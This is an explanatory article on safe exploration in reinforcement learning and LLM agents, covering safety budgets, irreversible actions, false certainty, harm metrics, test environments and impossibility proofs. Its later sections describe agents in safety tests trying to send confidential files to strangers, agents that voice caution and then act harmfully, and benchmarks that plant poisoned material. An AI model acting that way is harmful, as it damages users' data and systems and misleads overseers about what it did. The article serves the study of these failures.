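# Safe exploration: how to limit what a learning agent may try, and what false certainty costs

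## Why learning by trial can do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial without unacceptable damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The program must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these break equipment or hurt people.

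The phrase "safe exploration" dates from 2008 at the latest. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted learning programs to control industrial plants such as gas turbines, and asked how a program could gather experience on a working plant without wrecking it. Eight years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put the subject on the agenda of AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents. They used the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They considered safe exploration already "arguably the most studied" of the five. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still describes the list as a commonly cited taxonomy.

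### The setting

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to learn its way around a home with a staircase. The robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is its position, direction and remaining charge. It has four *actions*: go forward, turn left, turn right and head for the dock. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, such as one point per gram of dust collected. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. For example, going forward moves the robot twenty centimetres on parquet and ten on a thick rug, but at the top of the stairs it makes the robot fall to the bottom.

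The robot starts without access to the dynamics. At best it has a *world model*, its own learned or stated account of them, which it uses to predict what an action will do. Some learning programs build such a model explicitly, while others only estimate how much reward each action brings.

Researchers write this down as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, r, T)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $T$ is the number of steps in one episode, here one cleaning run. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ then has an expected total reward

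$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the agent looks for the policy that makes it as large as possible. (Many texts let the process run on without end and shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$.) The expectation depends on the true $P$, so the agent cannot simply calculate it. It has to go and collect data.

### Why an agent explores, and where that leads it

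If the robot always took the action that looked best so far, it would settle on the first passable route and might never find the dusty room behind the half-open door. *Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn what it does, not just for its expected reward. Common exploration methods do not account for danger.

The simplest exploration method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. If ε is 0.1 and there are four actions, a robot at the top of the stairs has a 2.5% chance of driving forward on each turn there, even if it rates that move lowest. After forty such turns, the chance that it has fallen is about 64%. Hans and colleagues rejected random and ε-greedy exploration as unsafe for this reason, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) found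 most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions".

Other methods deliberately send the agent into unfamiliar states. R-max, an algorithm with strong guarantees of efficient learning, adds the largest reward available in the problem to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. A household robot running R-max would therefore rate an untried staircase as highly as the best spot in the house. Novelty bonuses encourage exploration more gently. The agent maximises $e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the ordinary reward and $i_t$ is a bonus that shrinks with familiarity, for instance $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. With this formula, the bonus is 1 after one visit and falls to 0.1 after a hundred.

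Counting visits fails when almost every state is new, as with camera images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses prediction error as the bonus instead. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each game screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its error is high on screens unlike those it has trained on. The method did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles in which rewards are rare. In one charted episode, many of the spikes in the bonus came at fairly rare moments when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

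They also let novelty rewards continue past "game over". They argued that an agent whose future return drops to zero when it dies might become too risk-averse, when dying only means replaying the beginning. Agents driven by novelty alone found more rooms this way. This design is sensible for a game that restarts at once, but it would be a terrible way to train an agent to fly a helicopter.

A designer still cannot simply switch exploration off, because at first the agent has little data about either the dusty room or the staircase. Telling them apart takes knowledge from another source. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and note that choosing correctly takes little knowledge of tigers. They also suspect that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random moves, because an agent that consistently follows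 one bad plan gets further with it.

### A budget for harm, and when it applies

To limit harm one first has to represent it. The usual device is a *cost*, a harm signal $c(s,a)$ that the designer keeps separate from reward, and a *safety budget* $d$, the most cost that the designer will allow. With $J_c(\pi)$ defined like $J_r(\pi)$ but adding up costs, the constrained Markov decision process asks for

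$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. In this scheme, which the paper credits to Altman's 1999 work, the agent maximises reward while keeping harm below a set limit. An alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but the paper objects that nobody can compute the right penalty beforehand. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may be unable to learn anything.

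The constraint limits only the average cost, so it can allow rare but severe accidents. If a scraped chair leg has a cost of 1 and a fall down the stairs has a cost of 100, a robot that scrapes a chair once in ten runs has the same expected cost per run, 0.1, as a robot that never scrapes anything but falls once in a thousand runs. Both meet a budget of 0.1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can keep to such a budget and still produce isolated unsafe actions. Designers who want to guard against single bad events can use stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, or a separate limit for every state.

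There is a further gap in the formula, and people who meet the field for the first time often fall into it. The formula describes the policy that the agent ends up with. It puts no condition on the policies that the agent tries on the way there. A robot that goes down the stairs thirty times in its first month and never again has, in the end, a perfectly safe policy. Safe exploration asks for more. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent follows in episode $n$, then

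$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems guarantee safety only at convergence, so the agent may break the constraint while it learns. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) call the requirement of safety during learning the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning by constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and the "and/or" causes a good deal of confusion because the term can refer to either requirement or both.

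How much the distinction matters depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, the thirty falls do no harm and only the final policy counts, and most of reinforcement learning's successes have come in simulators. But a good simulator is often unavailable, especially when the agent deals with people or complicated physics, and then every mistake made while learning happens in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

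A *violation* is an event in which the agent breaks a safety constraint, during learning or afterwards. An *exploration limit* is a rule that determines which actions an agent may try in a given state without further approval. One example is "Never drive within half a metre of the stairs." Another is the bounded exploration that Amodei and colleagues describe, where the agent may act freely inside a region in which even the worst action is recoverable or limited in harm. For instance, a quadcopter may explore when it is high enough above the ground for someone to correct its mistakes. A limit can also be too tight to be useful. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies the constraint in every episode but learns nothing, so Vignola and colleagues require both safety in every episode and a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes.

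### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot that scrapes a chair leg can carry on and use what it has learned about chairs, but if it falls down the stairs and breaks, it can't use what it learned from the fall. An *irreversible action* is one after which no available sequence of actions restores what was lost.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced the trouble with standard exploration methods to the assumption behind their efficiency guarantees. This assumption, called ergodicity, is that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so every mistake can be undone. Most physical systems do not satisfy it. Their example is a helicopter that learns to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. They instead required that the agent be able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability $\delta$ whenever someone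 recalls it.

Damage can become unavoidable well before any of it is visible. Hans and colleagues call a state *critical* if at least one available action leads to disaster or makes it unavoidable, but a careful agent can still get out. In a *supercritical* state, no policy can guarantee avoiding disaster. Their simulated turbine earns more reward the more fuel it burns, but at high power the combustion chamber begins to hum, and the humming reinforces itself. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 3, their equations give a reward on arrival of about 3.3, close to the best the turbine can do. If the controller then cuts fuel as fast as it can, the next rewards are 2.2, −0.4 and −5.9, and a reward below −1 counts as damage. No other choice of actions avoids the damage either, so an agent that judged its safety by its present reward would see nothing wrong until it was too late.

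Some irreversible actions are good, though. A vacuum cleaner that empties its bin into the rubbish cannot undo this, but its owner wants it done. Ray and colleagues object to defining safety as reversibility because that definition rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

### Ignorance, chance and false certainty

An agent can fail to predict a result for two reasons. The first is chance in the environment. A robot's wheels may slip on a polished floor one time in twenty, and however much it drives, it can't predict which time is next. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. For example, the robot may not know whether the dark strip ahead is the border of a rug or the edge of a step. García and Fernández make the same distinction between "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty.

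An agent explores badly if it confuses randomness with its own ignorance. If it earns a bonus for every failed prediction, it can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which stays unpredictable and teaches it nothing. Burda and colleagues designed a prediction task with a fixed answer, partly to avoid this problem. The distinction also matters for safety, because a robot can reduce its safety margin for ignorance as it learns its surroundings but must always keep its margin for random wheel slip.

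An action can also be unsafe because the agent does not know how to undo it, even if it can be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent about to enter a place with two possible layouts, which it considers equally likely. Each layout has a safe way back, but a different one. The agent knows that a safe return exists, but going in is still unsafe because it cannot tell which route to take.

*False certainty* is high confidence in a wrong belief about the environment, which leads the agent to act without checking or caution. Imagine that our robot learned in single-storey flats, where every dark strip on the floor was the border of a rug. At the stairs it predicts with 99% confidence that the floor continues, and it drives ahead. It does so because it expects floor there, not because it is exploring, so setting ε to zero or removing every novelty bonus would not help. A limit that makes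 the agent stop when it is unsure would not stop the robot either, because its confidence is high.

The missing property is *calibration*, which means that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated agent that assigns 99% confidence to each of a thousand predictions is wrong about ten times. Yang and colleagues use a stricter definition in their proofs. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the real next state must always lie in that set. Checking that every state in the set is safe proves that the real next state is safe only if this condition holds.

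Amodei and colleagues classed this failure as a problem of robustness to changes between training and use, separate from safe exploration. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones, and they imagined an agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that there is a shortage. The two problems overlap when a system acts, because a limit that relies on the agent's doubt is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

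### Agents built on language models

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a programming interface. It loosely fits the scheme above. The state is the condition of files, accounts and running programs, most of which the agent cannot see. An action is a command or a click whose result comes back as text.

Developers train such models by reinforcement learning in software environments, and everything said so far applies to that training. In ordinary use, however, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, typically stay fixed. The agent keeps whatever it finds out about a particular computer system in the text of the current task, or at most in notes for later ones. It is still exploring when it runs an unfamiliar script to see what it prints, and it does so on somebody's working machine. It doesn't first go through a long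 series of episodes that ends in a finished policy someone could inspect. The agent also usually receives no cost signal while it works, so a safety budget can't be tracked unless someone builds a way to measure those costs.

An LLM agent also starts with strong expectations, unlike the vacuum cleaner, which had almost none. Its training text included many manuals and accounts of things going wrong. This is mostly a large advantage, because the agent need not delete a folder to find out what deletion does. But those expectations describe systems in general and may be wrong about the one it is working on. Suppose it has to clear out old files with a company's in-house tool. It adds an option that, in most tools of this kind, lists the files that would be deleted without deleting them. This tool ignores options it does not recognise, so the agent's cautious first step deletes the files.

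## How unsafe exploration is measured

Researchers measure unsafe exploration in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. Most are computed from the cost signal. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of training episodes, $c_{n,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $n$, and $C_n = \sum_t c_{n,t}$ is the total cost the agent incurs in episode $n$.

### Five ways to count harm

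The simplest measure is the average number of violations per episode, often over the last $K$ episodes of training:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=N-K+1}^{N}\ \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[c_{n,t} > 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This average treats a scraped chair leg and a fall down the stairs alike. It also depends on conventions that are easy to overlook. If the vacuum cleaner sits on a forbidden rug for forty steps, the formula gives forty violations, but a researcher who counts incidents would record one. And if a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls at step five has one violation and no time to commit more. It looks better than a robot that completes its run and scrapes two chairs.

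Cumulative cost covers the whole of training:

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_n.$$

Totaling accidents over the whole of training suits learning in the real world, where an accident in the first week matters as much as one in the last. Ray and colleagues divide the total by the number of steps taken, so that longer runs do not look worse just for being longer. Neither the total nor the rate shows whether the agent has stopped doing harm. Both also mean little unless the reward is reported with them, since a robot that does nothing scores zero.

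A third measure counts only the cost above the budget $d$:

$$E = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(0,\; C_n - d).$$

Suppose the budget is 25 and three episodes have costs of 75, 0 and 0. Their average is 25, so the agent appears to comply, but $E$ is 50. $E$ takes the maximum separately for each episode, so clean episodes can't cancel out a bad one. However, it doesn't count any harm below the budget.

$E$ can also keep growing for an agent that obeys its constraint in every episode, because the constraint limits the *expected* cost $J_c(\pi_n)$, while $C_n$ is a single random draw. A policy with an expected cost of 20 will sometimes incur a cost of 30. Researchers can instead estimate $J_c(\pi_n)$ by running each policy many times. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real machine every extra run could cause an accident.

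Irreversible failures need their own count. If $S_{\text{lost}}$ is the set of states from which nothing can restore what was lost, then

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent enters } S_{\text{lost}} \text{ in episode } n].$$

This count leaves out near misses and anything repairable, and someone has to decide beforehand which states belong in $S_{\text{lost}}$. That is awkward in cases like Hans and colleagues' turbine, which could no longer be saved even while its reward was still high. A researcher who records the failure when the damage appears will blame the wrong action.

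In simulation, $F$ can reach the hundreds because the simulator resets after each crash, but a single real robot stops learning at its first crash. For the real robot, the chance of survival is more informative. If each episode independently destroys the robot with probability $p$, it survives $N$ episodes with probability $(1-p)^N$. When $p = 0.001$, the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand episodes.

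The last measure comes from learning theory, where *regret* is the reward that an agent forgoes by not acting optimally from the start. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, count regret only while every policy the agent uses meets the budget:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ for every } n.$$

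Here $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy *among those that meet the budget*. The condition on the right is needed because an unsafe policy can earn more than $\pi_c^*$, and every episode in which it did so would otherwise lower the regret. But the condition disqualifies an agent for a single breach of any size, so the measure cannot distinguish a slight overrun from a disaster. Computing it also requires the true dynamics and the best safe policy, which nobody has outside a simulator or a toy problem, so it is mainly used in theorems.

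The safety and performance that such theorems guarantee depend on whether they cover all episodes or only the final policy, and on whether they discount later costs. Wendl and colleagues bound the regret summed over all episodes, because a guarantee about the final policy alone allows arbitrarily poor performance during learning. Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee about the final policy. Wendl and colleagues also discount costs, so harm at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as harm at the start. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same accident at step 0. Vignola and colleagues add up costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting, so a late accident counts in full.

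### A worked comparison

Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes. Agent A commits 500 violations in its first 1,000 episodes and none after that. Agent B commits 10 violations per 1,000 episodes throughout, for a total of 100. For simplicity, assume that A's expected number of violations per episode is 0.5 throughout its first 1,000 episodes, and that B's is always 0.01.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
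|---|---|---|
| Violations in the last 1,000 episodes | 0 | 10 |
| Violations in all 10,000 episodes | 500 | 100 |
| Expected violations above a budget of 0.02 per episode | 480 | 0 |
| Expected violations above a budget of 0.005 per episode | 495 | 50 |
| Episodes that meet the budget of 0.005 | 9,000 | 0 |

A does better on a test of the final policy, but B does better on the total. The comparison also depends on the budget. At 0.02 violations per episode, B is safe in every episode and A is not, so only B has a regret as Wendl and colleagues define it. At 0.005, B exceeds the budget in every episode, although its total excess is still about a tenth of A's.

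Which agent is better depends on facts that are not in the table. If both learned in a simulator, A's 500 violations harmed nobody, and A is clearly the better one to deploy. If they learned on real machines and their current violation rates continue, B's total will reach A's at episode 50,000, so A is better only if the agent will run for longer than that. If a violation destroys the machine, A would almost certainly be destroyed before it stopped committing violations. With a 50% chance of destruction in each early episode, it has about one chance in a thousand of surviving the first ten. B would last a hundred episodes on average.

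### Rare failures need very long tests

A's 9,000 clean episodes do not show that its violation rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

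Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. By this rule, the true failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 episodes without a failure. After A's 9,000 episodes without a failure, its true rate could still be about 1 in 3,000, which is much better than B's rate but would be terrible for a machine that works near people all day.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If each episode on a physical robot takes ten minutes, that is 5,000 hours, or about seven months nonstop. If one of the 30,000 episodes fails, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would need about 47,000 episodes in total, with no second failure, to bring it below 1 in 10,000. Testing can also cause damage, because a robot that fails once in 10,000 episodes would fail three times on average in 30,000.

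All of this assumes that the episodes are independent and that the policy stays fixed. Three hundred runs through the same flat with the furniture in the same places are much less informative than runs through three hundred different flats. During learning the policy changes constantly, so a clean record from last month describes an earlier policy. Testing alone is far too slow for very rare and very bad events, which is a large part of why people want proofs about safe exploration, even ones that rest on strong assumptions.

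### Test environments for reinforcement learning

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first shared sets of tests. It has eight small grid puzzles, each for a different safety problem. Besides the reward, each puzzle has a performance function that the agent cannot observe, which researchers use to check whether the agent did what its designers wanted. In the safe exploration puzzle, the agent is on an island and has to reach a goal without entering the water, both during and after learning. At each step it receives its distance from the nearest water. This keeps the test simple but makes it easier than most real tasks, since few robots can measure how far they are from danger.

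Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released two years later, moved the problem to simulated robots with continuous movement. The three robots are a simple point, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged walker. The three tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Each episode has a new random layout of obstacles, including hazardous patches of floor, fragile vases and moving objects. The aggregate cost is 1 for every step on which the robot touches or enters something it should not, and 0 otherwise.

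An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps, a figure that many later experiments keep. A robot can therefore be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps and stay within the limit. Over ten million training steps, or 10,000 episodes, it could take 250,000 unsafe steps and still satisfy the constraint in every episode. "Safe" in a results table often means only that the robot stayed within this limit. The limit is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but nobody would accept it as a standard for a robot working around real vases or children.

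Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this framework as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added new robots and tasks, versions in which the agent learns from camera images, problems with several agents, and running tasks in which the agent incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The Real-World RL suite of Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) starts from standard simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and adds the delays, noisy sensors, changing physical properties and safety constraints of real machines.

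These environments have lasted surprisingly well. In 2026, Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues tested their algorithms in Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite, and both added trials on robotic hardware. Using the same environments makes algorithms easier to compare, but it also means that the tests have the same weaknesses. Accidents in simulation can always be undone, and the designers have already specified everything that counts as harm, whereas in an unfamiliar house some accidents will be irreversible and nobody will have listed every possible harm.

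Starting policies also complicate the comparison. Wendl and colleagues start all the algorithms they compare from policies that come from earlier data or from a simulator. This is realistic and fair to the competing algorithms, but the violation count starts only when the new learning does, so it excludes any accidents during the earlier data collection.

### Measuring harm by language-model agents

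Without a ready-made cost signal, a tester of LLM agents has to work out what happened to the files, accounts and people involved, and whether it was harmful. The tester can have a second language model read a record of the agent's actions, or can run the agent in a disposable computer system and inspect the system afterwards.

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the first approach. The agent calls tools that are presented to it as real, but a language model invents their responses. Another language model then reads the transcript and scores it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used ToolEmu to test whether agents are safer when they can quit. As they describe it, ToolEmu has 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The user's request is always harmless but leaves out something important.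 In one of their examples, an agent has to give a delivery person called Alice Smith access to a home, and it may let in the wrong person if it does not clear up the ambiguity. The judging model gives each transcript a score from 0 to 3 for safety and another for helpfulness.

Emulation lets testers try things that no one would try for real. The emulated tools include bank accounts, hospital records, door locks and traffic control, and a tester can add a new one without building it. However, the harm is emulated too, so a flagged failure may not be one that could happen in reality. Human reviewers recruited by Ruan and colleagues judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be valid and possible in the real world.

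Bonagiri and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge, and it was also one of the twelve models they tested. Average scores can also hide disasters, as average costs do. An agent that scores 3 on two-thirds of cases and 0 on the rest has the same average score as one that scores 2 on every case.

These scores also do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. The emulator deliberately sets up situations in which the agent is likely to fail, so the failure rate is probably higher than in everyday work. Even if an agent completed all 144 cases without a failure, its failure rate on cases of the same kind could still be about 2%, by the formula above.

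*EvoRiskBench* (2026) takes the second approach. It tests agents that work on a computer where an attacker has planted poisoned material. Each run starts from the same prepared sandbox. The testers independently collect process and network events from the operating system, along with the final state of the environment, and keep this evidence separate from the agent's own record of its actions. A program specific to each case then checks for the harmful effect and returns 1 only if the evidence confirms that it occurred. An agent that only agrees to do something harmful, or tries and fails, gets a 0.

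Counting only confirmed effects reduces false alarms, but it misses unsafe attempts that fail by luck. An agent that tries to send confidential files to a stranger and is stopped only by a network error gets the same score as one that never tried. Counting both attempts and confirmed effects is useful for safe exploration, because confirmed effects measure the harm done, while attempts are better evidence of what the agent will do when the network works.

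Transcripts can also mislead because an agent may state that it recognises a constraint or a risk and then carry out the harmful action anyway. *REDAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents by running their actions as well as reading their words, calls this a "recognition-execution gap". A judge who gives credit for cautious text could easily score such an agent too high, whereas a check of the system is unaffected by how thoughtful the agent sounded.

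A correct output also doesn't prove that a run was harmless. *SINGED* (2026) gives agents routine jobs and several programs that are all described as doing the same thing. One item asks for a transcript of a speech recording and has three such programs, with similar names and matching descriptions. They produce the same output, and their code differs only as much as is needed to place a particular side effect on the machine. The request contains no hint about security. A grader that only compares the output with the expected text gives the agent full marks whichever program it ran, because the harm happens where neither the agent nor the grader checks.

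Inspecting the final state works only if the sandbox behaves like the real system. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that this condition fails in MedAgentBench, where agents work with medical records. When an agent writes to a record, it receives a message that the write succeeded, but no record changes, and the grader scores the message. The maintainers deliberately left out the write and documented that choice; the audit criticizes the false confirmation. If an agent in a safety test wrote a dangerous order into such a system, a later search of the records would find nothing wrong.

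Even with a faithful sandbox, a yes-or-no result gives a deleted temporary file and a deleted customer database equal weight. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes grading a compromised agent's actions on a seven-level scale, according to how reversible they are, how widely they reach and what privileges they use. The scale comes from research on attacks, but it would suit mistakes an agent makes without being attacked just as well. It would also bring tests of LLM agents closer to those in reinforcement learning, which count irreversible failures separately.

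### Inefficient trials and harmful trials

All the measures so far are about harm. Others assess how well an agent explores, and it is easy to mistake a good score on those for evidence of safety.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these. The researchers wanted to measure both exploration and exploitation, which means using what one already knows, from an agent's actions alone, since outsiders usually cannot see how a language model arrives at its choices. They placed agents on a grid map that is revealed only as the agent moves. Tasks with prerequisites are scattered over the map, so the agent may have to complete A and B before C counts. The tasks have meaningless codes for names so that the model cannot guess the order from general knowledge.

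At each step, the method identifies the productive destinations. If the agent knows of no task that is ready to complete, it has to explore, and the productive destinations are the unvisited cells next to those it has seen. If the final goal is ready, or no unvisited cells remain, it has to exploit. Otherwise, it can do either. A move that neither reaches nor approaches a productive destination counts as an exploration error, an exploitation error or both, depending on which of these cases applied.

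This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between several destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a staleness score over the moves since the agent last made progress:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t.$$

The term $c_t$ counts closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts passages along the same connection beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. An agent that walks down a dead-end corridor of three cells and comes back has closed no loop, used each connection twice and visited no cell more than twice, so its score is 0. If it starts down the corridor again, its first step is the third use of one connection and the third visit to the middle cell, so the score rises to 2. When there are several productive destinations, any rise in the score counts as an error, even if the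 move brings the agent nearer to one of them.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, with three random seeds each. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error had a strong linear relation to the success rate, with an $R^2$ of 0.947. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For exploitation errors, $R^2$ was 0.006, which is practically no relation.

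The design of the task partly explains the first figure, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. An agent must find the tasks before it can complete them, and one that finds very little has few opportunities to misuse what it knows. The error values also depend on the path the agent took. GPT-4.1's exploration error was 0.123 in the comparison of prompts and 0.297 in the comparison with and without a memory aid, though its success rate was 63% both times. Park and colleagues recommend using the values to summarise behaviour, not to rank agents by overall quality.

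Small changes to the model's setup had large effects. Giving GPT-4.1 a structured record of the map and the tasks so far raised its success rate from 63% to about 93% and cut its exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053. An instruction to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. In a separate test with a few tasks about cooking pasta, the familiar names raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors than before.

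These measures don't cover safety, because nothing on the map can hurt anyone. By definition, a step into an unvisited cell counts as progress, never as an error. If that cell were the top of a staircase, a robot's first fall would count as good exploration, and only hesitating in the hallway would count against it. Similarly, an LLM agent that lists the same folder four times is inefficient but harmless, while running an unknown script once on a live database may be a very efficient way to learn what it does and also destroy the data. Park and colleagues warn that their error measures "can also make unsafe agents look better if used alone" and recommend adding human review and hard limits on actions.

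The same caution applies to measures of coverage. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore an environment without a task and records the percentage of predefined checkpoints they discover. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks reduced the average coverage of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 28.5% to 18.8%. The trained model has fewer chances to cause damage while exploring, but it then acts with less knowledge of its surroundings, so lower coverage does not by itself make it safer. The benchmark results also showed that ineffective exploration can worsen later task performance. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to define harm in such an environment and measure it both while the agent explores and while it performs its task.

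## Why an agent needs prior knowledge or help

No learning algorithm can guarantee that an agent avoids lasting harm if the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and gets no help. A problem with only two actions is enough to prove this.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and only once. One button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

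Suppose the agent presses the left button with probability $p$. If the left button leads to Heaven, the agent goes wrong with probability $1-p$ and then forgoes $T$ units of reward over $T$ steps, so its expected regret is $(1-p)T$. If the right button leads to Heaven, its expected regret is $pT$. The two add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more:

$$\max\{(1-p)T,\ pT\} \ge \frac{T}{2}.$$

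The agent can do no better than toss a fair coin, so its expected loss per step stays at one half however long it runs. If it could switch buttons after one step, it would lose at most one unit of reward and choose correctly from then on.

Caution doesn't help much either. Pressing a third button that pays 0.5 forever would keep the agent out of Hell, but the agent would still earn $T/2$ less than it would in Heaven.

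### Optimal in the end

Perhaps low regret is too much to ask. A designer might settle for an agent that makes mistakes early on, as long as it eventually acts as well as anyone could from wherever it then stands. Theorists call this *asymptotic optimality*. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^*(h_t)$ the highest value that any policy could reach from there. The strong version requires that

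$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is very forgiving. An agent in Hell meets it at once, because no policy does any better there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

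The proof depends on the agent being unable to rule out any computable environment that fits what it has seen. Suppose our robot vacuum cleaner has driven off the top step $n$ times, survived, and decided never to do it again. In one such environment, fall $n+1$ earns the maximum reward forever. To be optimal there too, the robot has to try again. The same argument applies to every computable course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring, so the agent tries all of them infinitely often. If each attempt at one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $m$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

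The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action permanently brings the agent close to maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". An agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring. But the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even if the assumption is false.

I would be wrong to read this as a proof that every learning machine destroys itself.

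The agent is doomed because it must be optimal in *every* computable environment, including absurd ones in which the hundredth fall leads to paradise. A designer can drop that requirement only by deciding in advance that some possibilities are not worth testing, and that decision is a form of prior knowledge. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested the idea and so never found out.

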